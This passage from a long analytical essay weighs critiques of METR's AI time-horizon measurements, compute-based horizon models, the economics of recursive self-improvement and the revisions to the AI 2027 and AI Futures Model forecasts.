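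METR concedes much of this in its January 2026 note, writing that few people timed each task and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. It argues that the study was meant to find the doubling time, and that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If the testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, correcting the error would halve all horizons but leave the doubling time the same. Even if the error grew from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of two on the longest, the true range would be 12 doublings instead of 13, and the doubling time would be only about 8 percent longer.

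ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic level error as large as the typical difference between human testers would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, shifting the forecast date by a little over four months. Memorisation looks less serious than Witkin feared, since most models' horizons, with the exception of Opus 4.6's, barely changed when METR tested them with private tasks.

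Witkin's objection about realism is harder to dismiss. METR scored its tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, and Witkin points out that no model in the 2025 study succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the messier half. He thinks this should have been the main result. METR agrees that agents do worse on messy tasks and that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. It also reports similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons differ. If those trends are sound, horizons on realistic tasks would be shorter than the ones METR measured but would grow at about the same rate.

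Witkin does not accept the results from these other domains as independent evidence. In a reply to a reader on Transformer, he objects that annotators guessed many of the human times and that AI companies tune their models heavily for all the tests involved. He concludes that the chart should change the views only of someone who doubted that AI was getting better at software engineering.

If the measurements overstate the length of tasks AI can complete by a factor of ten, every target arrives a year later at the current pace. That is a serious error, but the forecast would still be somewhat informative. The measured growth would be uninformative only if the errors increased from one model generation to the next. Training models for the tests could have that effect. METR acknowledges that companies can train on any automatically graded task, which makes it hard to build such tasks without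 overestimating real-world performance. If companies have trained more intensively on such tasks since 2024, some of the recent acceleration is specific to the kind of task METR uses, and more accurate measurements of how long humans take would not correct for this.

Marcus objects mainly to the 50 percent bar and the restriction to software. On reliability, METR replies that its 50 and 80 percent horizons follow similar trends, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If so, requiring 80 percent success adds a fixed delay. METR's standard fit puts the 50 percent horizon for Opus 4.6 at about ten times the 80 percent horizon, a delay of 12 months at the current pace. The noise correction lowers the ratio to about six and the delay to nine months. Marcus is right that nobody has data at 95 or 99 percent. If the gap between the 50 percent horizon and the horizons at those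 rates were widening, the doubling time for reliable work would be longer, and METR's two measured horizons might not show it.

Measuring only software tasks also shifts the date by a fixed amount if other domains improve at the same rate. At the current pace, operating a computer by sight would be 19 to 24 months behind software. But Marcus suspects that much of the recent progress comes from tools such as code interpreters and automatic verification, which suit programming and mathematics best. In that case, other domains would improve more slowly and the delay would keep growing.

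Marcus also objects to assuming that the doublings will continue, which he compares to predicting an adult's weight from a baby's first four months. Perfect measurements would not remove this doubt. METR replies that an exponential fits the record up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that it has seen no sign of slowing. METR says it does not fit an S-shaped trend with a ceiling because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would give very different estimates of the ceiling.

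### Errors that grow with task length

METR's argument from 13 doublings is stronger for the long-run trend than for the recent one, because the horizon doubled only six times in the 21 months from o1's 39 minutes to about 40 hours in September 2026. If METR's human times are right at 39 minutes but twice too long at 40 hours, the horizon is really 20 hours and has doubled five times, every 4.25 months instead of every 3.5. It would then reach a work-year 28 months after September 2026 instead of 20.

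Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague of the January note's author, raised this problem about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured times. There were also few tasks meant to track that year's progress. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by shash42, counts only 14 tasks with human times of one to four hours, the range in which it places the year's best horizons.

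The direction of the error is uncertain. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), by the pseudonymous abstractapplic, gives reasons for both directions. Testers could drop tasks on which they were stuck, and most had to stop after eight hours. The times for successful attempts at hard tasks therefore come from people who happened to be quick, and are probably too short. Estimated times could be too long. No tester completed abstractapplic's own task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester whom abstractapplic had recruited. Both earned more if the reported time was longer. Abstractapplic believes the playtester was honest but does not trust the estimates in general.

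Including failed human attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent and makes a forecast one to two months earlier. METR's noise correction makes it later. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger testers. If so, an ordinary professional would need longer for those tasks than METR recorded, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. This possible bias remains untested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check it.

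## Models that tie the horizon to computing power

The forecasts so far extend the trend in horizons over time. But AI companies achieved longer horizons by putting more and more computing power ("compute") into training and research, and that compute grew at a nearly constant rate from 2019 to 2025. While it did, the trend could be plotted equally well against time or compute. If compute growth slows, forecasts that extend the trend over time will give dates that are too early.

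In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a member of METR's staff advises against extending the trend much past a work-month. Compute growth might slow around 2030, which could slow the trend, but AI may be doing much of the research by then, which could speed it up.

Forecasters used compute to predict AI progress long before METR measured time horizons. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain. It counted better algorithms as extra compute, an idea known as effective compute, and gave a median date of 2050 for human-level AI. The newer models also use effective compute, but they predict the horizon, which is a measured quantity.

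### From compute to the horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, divide a company's research and development compute into two parts. Training compute, $C$, goes into making the model. Experimental compute, $E$, goes into trying out ideas for better algorithms. A third quantity, $A$, measures how good the algorithms are, on a scale where doubling $A$ has the same effect as doubling $C$. The 50 percent horizon, $Y$, depends only on the product of the two, which is effective compute:

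$$Y = F(AC)$$

Their second equation, a standard one in the economics of innovation, describes how algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda, \beta > 0$$

Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. More experiments raise it, and better algorithms lower it, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. If experimental compute grows steadily, $A$ settles into a pace at which the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. Writing $g_X$ for the growth rate of $X$ (strictly, of its logarithm), this means

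$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

Algorithms therefore improve quickly only while experimental compute grows quickly. Whitfill and colleagues say that, at recent rates of compute growth, the growth rate of $A$ moves halfway to its new value within months after a change in compute growth, so they ignore the transition.

The first equation gives the growth of the horizon:

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

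Here $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent and the algorithms stay the same. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, $R$, then $g_C$ and $g_E$ both equal $g_R$, and

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_R$$

Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so $\gamma$ must have been constant over that period. That is possible only if $F$ is a power law, $Y \propto (AC)^{\gamma}$. If the power law continues to hold, the horizon's growth rate stays proportional to that of compute:

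$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

A compute slowdown has a severe effect because it enters the formula twice. The company trains its models with less compute than it otherwise would and runs fewer experiments to improve its algorithms.

### A check on two families of models

A power law between horizon and training compute can be tested without using dates. Among models built with the same algorithms, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They estimated the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks and ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than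 METR usually does.

A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91 percent of the variation, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The trend levelled off at the top of the range. One possible reason is that Meta trained all three Llama sizes on the same body of text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. When the researchers replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same training result, the share of variation explained rose to 95 percent.

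The estimated slope is 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon through training compute alone takes 4.6 times as much. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI. With that value, horizons should grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute. This is close to the observed result, since OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons rose at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025.

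The test covers only the first equation, though. It uses two families of finished models to measure how the horizon responds to training compute, so it can't show that algorithms stop improving when experiments become scarce. Most of the disagreement about compute is over that claim. The slope also implies that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, with a confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

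### The delays

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's forecast of its own spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018 to 2025 rate, and that total compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029 to 2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

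| Target | Success rate | Delay against the seven-month trend |
|---|---|---|
| Work-week | 50% | 2 years |
| Work-month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Work-month | 80% | 7 years |

The slowdown delays distant targets more, because more of the progress toward them happens during the slow period. Targets set at higher success rates are also delayed more, since the 80 percent horizon has further to grow when the slowdown begins.

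If the horizon kept doubling at the pace these delays imply, it would reach a work-year roughly seven or eight years later than on the old trend. The horizon doubles about twice between a work-week and a work-month, which takes 14 months on the old trend. The slowdown adds two years, so each doubling takes about 19 months.

If extra compute brings diminishing returns, the delays become much longer. Whitfill and colleagues refitted their data with a slope that could fall as compute rises, which improved the fit slightly, to 97 percent. The projected delay in reaching a work-week horizon then grew from two years to seven. They consider the evidence for a falling slope weak, and later results have not supported it. If the second-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, the horizon reached a work-week in September 2026, well ahead of even the old trend.

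### What halving compute growth does

If the growth rate of compute halved, a company that had been quadrupling its compute every year would still double it every year. Assuming the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, the horizon's doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2 months.

Slower compute growth has a smaller effect under other assumptions about algorithms. If human researchers also contribute to better algorithms, and hiring continues at its old pace, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace regardless of compute, horizon growth would fall by only about 26 percent (again taking $\lambda/\beta$ as 0.95). The next table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, with compute growth halving immediately.

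| Assumption | Doubling time | Wait for a work-month | Wait for a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth does not slow | 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| Halves; algorithms unaffected | 4.8 months | 10 months | 27 months |
| Halves; hiring continues | 6.5 months | 13 months | 37 months |
| Halves; full proportionality | 7.2 months | 15 months | 41 months |

The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. Suppose the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months until January 2028, and compute growth then falls by as much as it eventually does in OpenAI's projection. By then the horizon is about 870 hours, already past a work-month, so the slowdown doesn't delay that milestone. The horizon reaches a work-year about seven months late, around the end of 2028. In the original calculation, the same slowdown delayed the work-month by four years because Whitfill and colleagues started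 from a slower trend, with most of the doublings still to come when growth slowed.

These figures may understate the effect of a slowdown, because the formula assumes that a better algorithm immediately produces a better model. A LessWrong post on a company that loses nine-tenths of its compute, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, identifies a similar shortcut in its own takeoff model. A company benefits from a new algorithm only by training a model with it, and this company can do that training only a tenth as fast.

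### How fast compute can grow

In 2025, Epoch AI expected the growth rate of computing power to roughly halve. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and its stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* put the date nearer 2035, so reaching that size would take about ten years instead of five, at half the growth rate.

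The argument is that larger investments take longer to turn into working machines, and investors want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next.

| Company's investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
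| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase adds about a year, though it says the effect could be as small as four months. Builders sometimes move much faster, as when xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. A company can also protect its training runs for a year or two by diverting compute from other uses, but in the equations above, diverting it from experiments would make algorithms improve more slowly.

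Spending in 2026 shows no such slowdown. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made more than $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, up from about $640 billion in their January guidance. Given Epoch AI's lead times, much of this money will not become working compute until 2027 or 2028, so compute growth looks unlikely to fall sharply before the horizon reaches a work-month in the base case.

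Spending may grow somewhat more slowly in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the large cloud companies. That is 59 percent more than the $730 billion for 2026, but growth would be lower if the bank counted more than these four companies. If research compute grew at the same rate as spending, a fall in growth from 84 to 59 percent would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from 3.6 months to about 4.7. Nvidia's Colette Kress expects a higher total, about $1.3 trillion from the five largest companies, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, a German stock-market report. SpaceX, which owns Colossus, plans to increase spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites the Financial Times.

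Capital spending is only a rough guide to research compute, because these companies also buy machines to serve customers and to rent to others. If power or memory chips become scarce and their prices rise, companies can meet their spending targets but get less compute than expected, and the assumption that compute per dollar keeps growing at the old rate would fail. In one small example of a supply limit, Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers.

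Money may become the tighter limit. Google, Meta and Amazon all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter, and Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta $95 billion. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected growth to slow once companies had built campuses that draw 5 gigawatts and cost about $200 billion each. Amazon alone now plans to spend more than that in one year. The commenter thought that the horizon in 2030 to 2032 would exceed a work-month at 50 percent success but not at 80 percent.

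Companies can also delay their own training runs. Anthropic postponed the start of its next large run from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, according to the blog Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Its writer objects that nobody outside the company can verify either date. A single six-week delay pushes back every later target by about six weeks at most. Anthropic also wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. If that wait recurred with each new model, it could lengthen the doubling time.

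### When AI does part of the research

Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more compute. This follows from the second equation, which assumes that compute is the only input to better algorithms, so adding human or AI researchers makes no difference.

The faster doubling since 2025 is hard to reconcile with that assumption. A seven-month doubling time means the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time means it grows tenfold. If the old ratio of horizon growth to compute growth still held, research compute would also have to be growing about tenfold a year. Capital spending has grown 1.84-fold a year, so better chips and a larger share of compute for research would have to supply a further factor of more than five every year.

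METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled since October 2025 (1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused this. METR attributed most of the change to AI. Readers outside the company can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

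Ruling out training compute still leaves experimental compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Counting that expansion, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, against METR's 80 percent. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

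$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

If AI makes researchers four times as productive, progress speeds up 2.1-fold if compute stays the same and fourfold if compute also quadruples.

Even so, experimental compute can hardly explain the whole change. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, if training compute grows as before, progress at 1.9 times the old pace requires the exponential growth rate of experimental compute to rise 2.8-fold. A company that had been expanding its experimental compute fourfold a year would have to expand it about fiftyfold a year. Some of the acceleration must therefore come from an input the model leaves out, unless its estimate of how much experiments improve algorithms is badly wrong.

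Once research labour counts, proportionality breaks down. Whitfill and colleagues' version with researchers included, using their estimates, comes to roughly

$$g_Y \approx 0.60\, g_R + 0.29\, g_L$$

where $g_L$ is the growth rate of research labour. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold a year to twofold. To keep the horizon growing at its old rate, effective research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year. No company can hire people that fast, but AI systems doing research could raise the effective total by that much for a while. They need compute to run, though, so a severe shortage would limit them too.

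The proportional rule then gives dates that are too late for any path of compute growth, and the error grows as AI takes over more of the research. Slower compute growth would still delay the target, but by less than the rule predicts.

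## Models in which AI speeds up its own development

An AI company that uses its models for research gets more done as the models improve, and the extra research makes the next models better. Two things slow this loop. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort. They must also test their ideas on computers, and a company with ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips cannot run ten times as many experiments. Progress speeds up by itself only if the extra research from better models more than makes up for both limits.

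### When the loop sustains itself

Whitfill and colleagues' equation for better algorithms can cover AI researchers if $R$ now stands for research effort, which combines human staff, AI researchers and experimental compute:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} R^{\lambda}$$

As before, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms, and a larger $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Two more relations close the loop:

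$$Q \propto (AC)^{s}, \qquad R \propto Q^{r}$$

The capability of the best model, $Q$, rises with effective compute, $AC$, and research effort rises with capability. If $r$ were 0.5, a model that was 1 percent more capable would add 0.5 percent to research effort. Suppose that staff and every kind of compute stay fixed. Substituting then gives the growth rate of algorithms:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda r s - \beta}$$

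The growth rate rises as algorithms improve if $\lambda r s$ is greater than $\beta$, or

$$G = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, r\, s > 1$$

When $G$ is below 1, progress without new people or chips gets slower and slower. When it is exactly 1, progress is exponential.

Suppose a company hires enough people to raise its research effort permanently by 10 percent. Its algorithms and models eventually become better than they would otherwise have been, which adds $G$ times 10 percent to its research effort. That addition leads to another, $G$ times as large, and so on. If $G$ is 0.6, the additions are 6 percent, 3.6 percent, 2.2 percent and so on, for a sum of 15 percent. Including the original 10 percent, research effort rises by 25 percent. If $G$ is 1.2, each addition is larger than the last and the total has no limit.

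A loop below the threshold can still speed up growth considerably. If staff and compute keep growing at steady rates, these equations imply that effective compute eventually grows $1/(1-G)$ times as fast as it would if AI did no research, or 2.5 times as fast when $G$ is 0.6. Once growth settles at this new pace, the doubling time is constant again, as in the base case, but shorter.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

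When $G$ is above 1, every doubling of $A$ raises the growth rate by the same factor, so each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. The same is true of the horizon if it is a power of effective compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. If the first doubling takes a time $D$ and each later one takes 15 percent less, then $n$ doublings take

$$D\,(1 + 0.85 + 0.85^2 + \dots + 0.85^{\,n-1}) = D \times \frac{1 - 0.85^{\,n}}{0.15}$$

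As $n$ grows, $0.85^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds $D/0.15$, or about 6.7 times the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the limit is 24 months.

| Doublings | Horizon multiplied by | Months if each doubling is 15 percent shorter | Months at a constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 13.4 | 18 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 19.3 | 36 |
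| 20 | about 1 million | 23.1 | 72 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 24.0 | 144 |

The horizon passes any length at all before the 24 months are over.

Progressively faster doublings hardly change the forecast dates for nearby targets. A 40-hour horizon is about two doublings short of a work-month, so the speedup brings that target forward by only about two weeks. It brings a work-year forward by about six months.

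The limit depends heavily on how much the doubling time shrinks with each doubling. It is two years away if the shrinkage is 15 percent, three years at 10 percent, and six years at 5 percent. Yet after two doublings, the 5 percent and 15 percent curves are only 11 days apart, too close to distinguish with measurements as noisy as METR's.

### An estimate of the loop's strength

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to quantify the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as progress that speeds up through AI alone, with no growth in human staff or compute. Even fully automated research would not guarantee it, because ideas could get harder to find faster than the AIs doing the research improved.

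They measure capability with the ECI and count each extra point as the same proportional gain. The condition then depends on three quantities:

- **Return to research** ($\lambda/\beta$). When growth is steady, this equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be threefold a year, so the ratio is 1.
- **Capability from better algorithms** ($s$). Across past models, the ECI rises about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. They assume better algorithms help as much as more compute.
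- **Research effort from better models** ($r$). They found almost no direct evidence for this one.

They therefore solve for $r$. Since $1 \times r \times 6.5$ must exceed 1, $r$ must exceed about 0.15, which means each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

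The actual gain appears to be smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a spring 2026 survey Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude sped them up by a factor of four. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which makes $G$ about 0.6. Crossing the threshold would have required a speed-up of roughly ten times.

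Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Faster engineering also raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because research involves more than engineering. Both points lower the estimate. But 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and the value has probably been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the loop could cross the threshold later even though it had not by September.

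A loop at 0.6 can eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast, so an acceleration like the 1.9-fold one METR reported at Anthropic does not show that the loop has passed the threshold.

A higher return to research could reverse this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. If algorithms improved tenfold while research effort grew threefold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, below the estimated 9. But research effort may be growing more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort without faster algorithmic progress would raise the threshold again. AI companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research budgets.

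Spending gives another way to estimate $r$. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, $r$ equals the share it spends on running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how far a more capable model can replace extra copies of a weaker one. Cunningham and colleagues put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3, using estimates from 2023. For $r$ to reach 0.15, a company would therefore have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers, but no company publishes this share.

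### Why an acceleration might stop

None of these quantities has to stay constant. If AI gets better at writing code but not at choosing experiments, the human researchers who choose them will limit progress, and further gains in coding will add little. A shortage of compute for experiments could have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research compute on work other than final training runs. Economists have tried to measure how well extra researchers can replace experimental compute, but the results so far are inconclusive.

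Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which the condition holds for a while and then fails. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that step's compute to a tenth, the total falls to 55 percent of what it was. Eliminating the step would lower the total only to 50 percent. Other improvements have a physical limit. For example, chip software that already reaches 50 percent efficiency can at most double it.

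Some algorithms also help only in larger training runs. In an extreme case, capability equals training compute multiplied by either training compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms then raise capability only until they match the available compute, after which the company must buy more chips to make further progress. AI research alone could not sustain an acceleration in this case. The acceleration could continue if better AI brought in enough revenue to buy those chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this wider loop to be slower.

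To speed up its own development, AI needs only the skills that improve algorithms, and programs can check much of that work automatically. Its progress might therefore accelerate in coding and mathematics but continue at the old pace in messier jobs. METR's tasks are mostly checkable in this way, so the recursive-improvement and slow-conversion scenarios could both come true, with the measured horizon growing superexponentially while useful work lags far behind.

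### The AI 2027 forecast and its critic

Forecasters had built shrinking doubling times into their models more than a year before Cunningham and colleagues published their model. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) supported the scenario with *Timelines Forecast*, which estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder. A company reaches that point when it can use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

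Their simpler method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each simulated future follows one of three curves.

| Curve | Each doubling takes | Lifland's probability | Jurkovic's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 10 percent less time | 45% | 40% |
| Exponential | the same time | 45% | 50% |
| Subexponential | 10 percent more time | 10% | 10% |

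The simulation then brings the date forward to allow for AI speeding up research and adds a few months for making the system fast and cheap enough.

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, and Jurkovic thought 1.5 months. At a constant doubling time, the longer horizon would take 28 months more to reach. Yet both got a median of 2027 from this method, because the required horizon makes little difference when the curve is about to rise steeply.

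Their other method forecasts when AI will outscore nearly all human attempts on RE-Bench, then adds time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. For example, both forecasters allowed three months for AI to learn to handle large codebases. This method gave a median of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. After they allowed for factors outside both methods, their overall medians were 2030 and 2028 respectively.

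In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym went through the code and published a long critique, aimed mainly at the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, around the end of 2028. The starting horizon does not affect that date, so AI that could manage only nanosecond tasks in 2025 would still have an infinite horizon by then.

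METR's 11 data points gave little support for this shape. The physicist fitted two curves with three parameters each, and both matched the data about equally well. By 2030, one curve projected an infinite task length and the other a few months. Lifland and Jurkovic had also fixed the shrinkage at 10 percent, although it was among the numbers that most affected the model's result.

Other objections concerned the simulation itself. Even the "exponential" futures grew faster than exponentially, because the simulation applied AI's speed-up of research to all of them. Applied to past years, the formula for that speed-up implied that AI had made research more than 50 percent faster since 2022, while Jurkovic's estimate was 3 to 30 percent. In the RE-Bench method, the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen, not the curve fitted to past scores.

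Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the scenario, conceded several errors and paid the critic $500. The odd result for 2022 came from a bug: the code interpolated the speed-up itself when it should have interpolated the speed-up minus 1, since a speed-up of 1 means no help. Halfway between 1.1 and 8.5, it gave 3.06 instead of 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic now note that this moved the model's median by about nine months, and have added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Together, the corrections and other improvements moved Lifland's median under the horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

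They defended the superexponential curve, and Lifland came to think that 45 percent had been too low. They argued, as Kwa and colleagues had, that an AI system able to do every human task would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They also argued that very long tasks all draw on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, whereas one-minute tasks depend on many separate pieces of knowledge, so an improvement in planning would help with many long tasks at once. They replied to the nanosecond example that a model with a much shorter horizon would be on an earlier part of the curve, where the doubling time should be longer.

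That answers the objection about the starting horizon, but not the critic's main point. The two arguments give reasons to expect growth to bend upwards at some stage, but they do not establish whether it bends at a horizon of an hour or a year, or by how much. Lifland guesses, from his experience of coding projects, that the bend becomes substantial between weeks and months.

METR's later measurements do not settle the question either. If the fall in doubling time since o1, from 117 to 97 days, is real, each doubling was about 6 percent shorter than the last, but an error in one model's estimated horizon could account for the whole fall.

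### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the calculation behind *AI 2027* with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates AI speeding up its own research in three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, AI so useful that an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third stage, AI improves itself without needing human researchers.

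Automating coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of compute to run them. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, so it still helps when compute is scarce. Progress is fastest in simulations where taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In some of these, superintelligence arrives within months of the Superhuman AI Researcher. In others, the acceleration fades until the company gets more compute.

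The new model's median date for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2027 to 2028 in the old one. Most of the change came from assuming that AI speeds up its own development less before coding is fully automated. The forecasters made this revision without much new evidence about AI itself.

By April their dates were moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), mainly because of METR's new measurements. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings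 the date forward by about six months.

### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Until August, this estimate was based on METR's horizons, which meant guessing both the required horizon and the shape of the curve. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call these huge weaknesses, because there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and different views about superexponential growth give vastly different dates. They added two alternatives to the horizon-based estimate.

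The modelers trust coding uplift most, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Their model includes a curve for how the share of coding that AI can do rises with capability. Today's uplift and its growth rate determine that curve, which shows the capability at which AI can do all the coding alone.

The other alternative uses the leading AI company's annualised revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters extend that relation to the revenue they would expect when an Automated Coder arrives. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company reserves for customers.

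Each forecaster runs the model with all three methods and combines the results using personal weights. For coding uplift, they also offer a version simple enough to work by hand. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

$$\text{wait} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{uplift at Automated Coder} - 1}{\text{uplift today} - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings and takes about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

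| Inputs | Doublings needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
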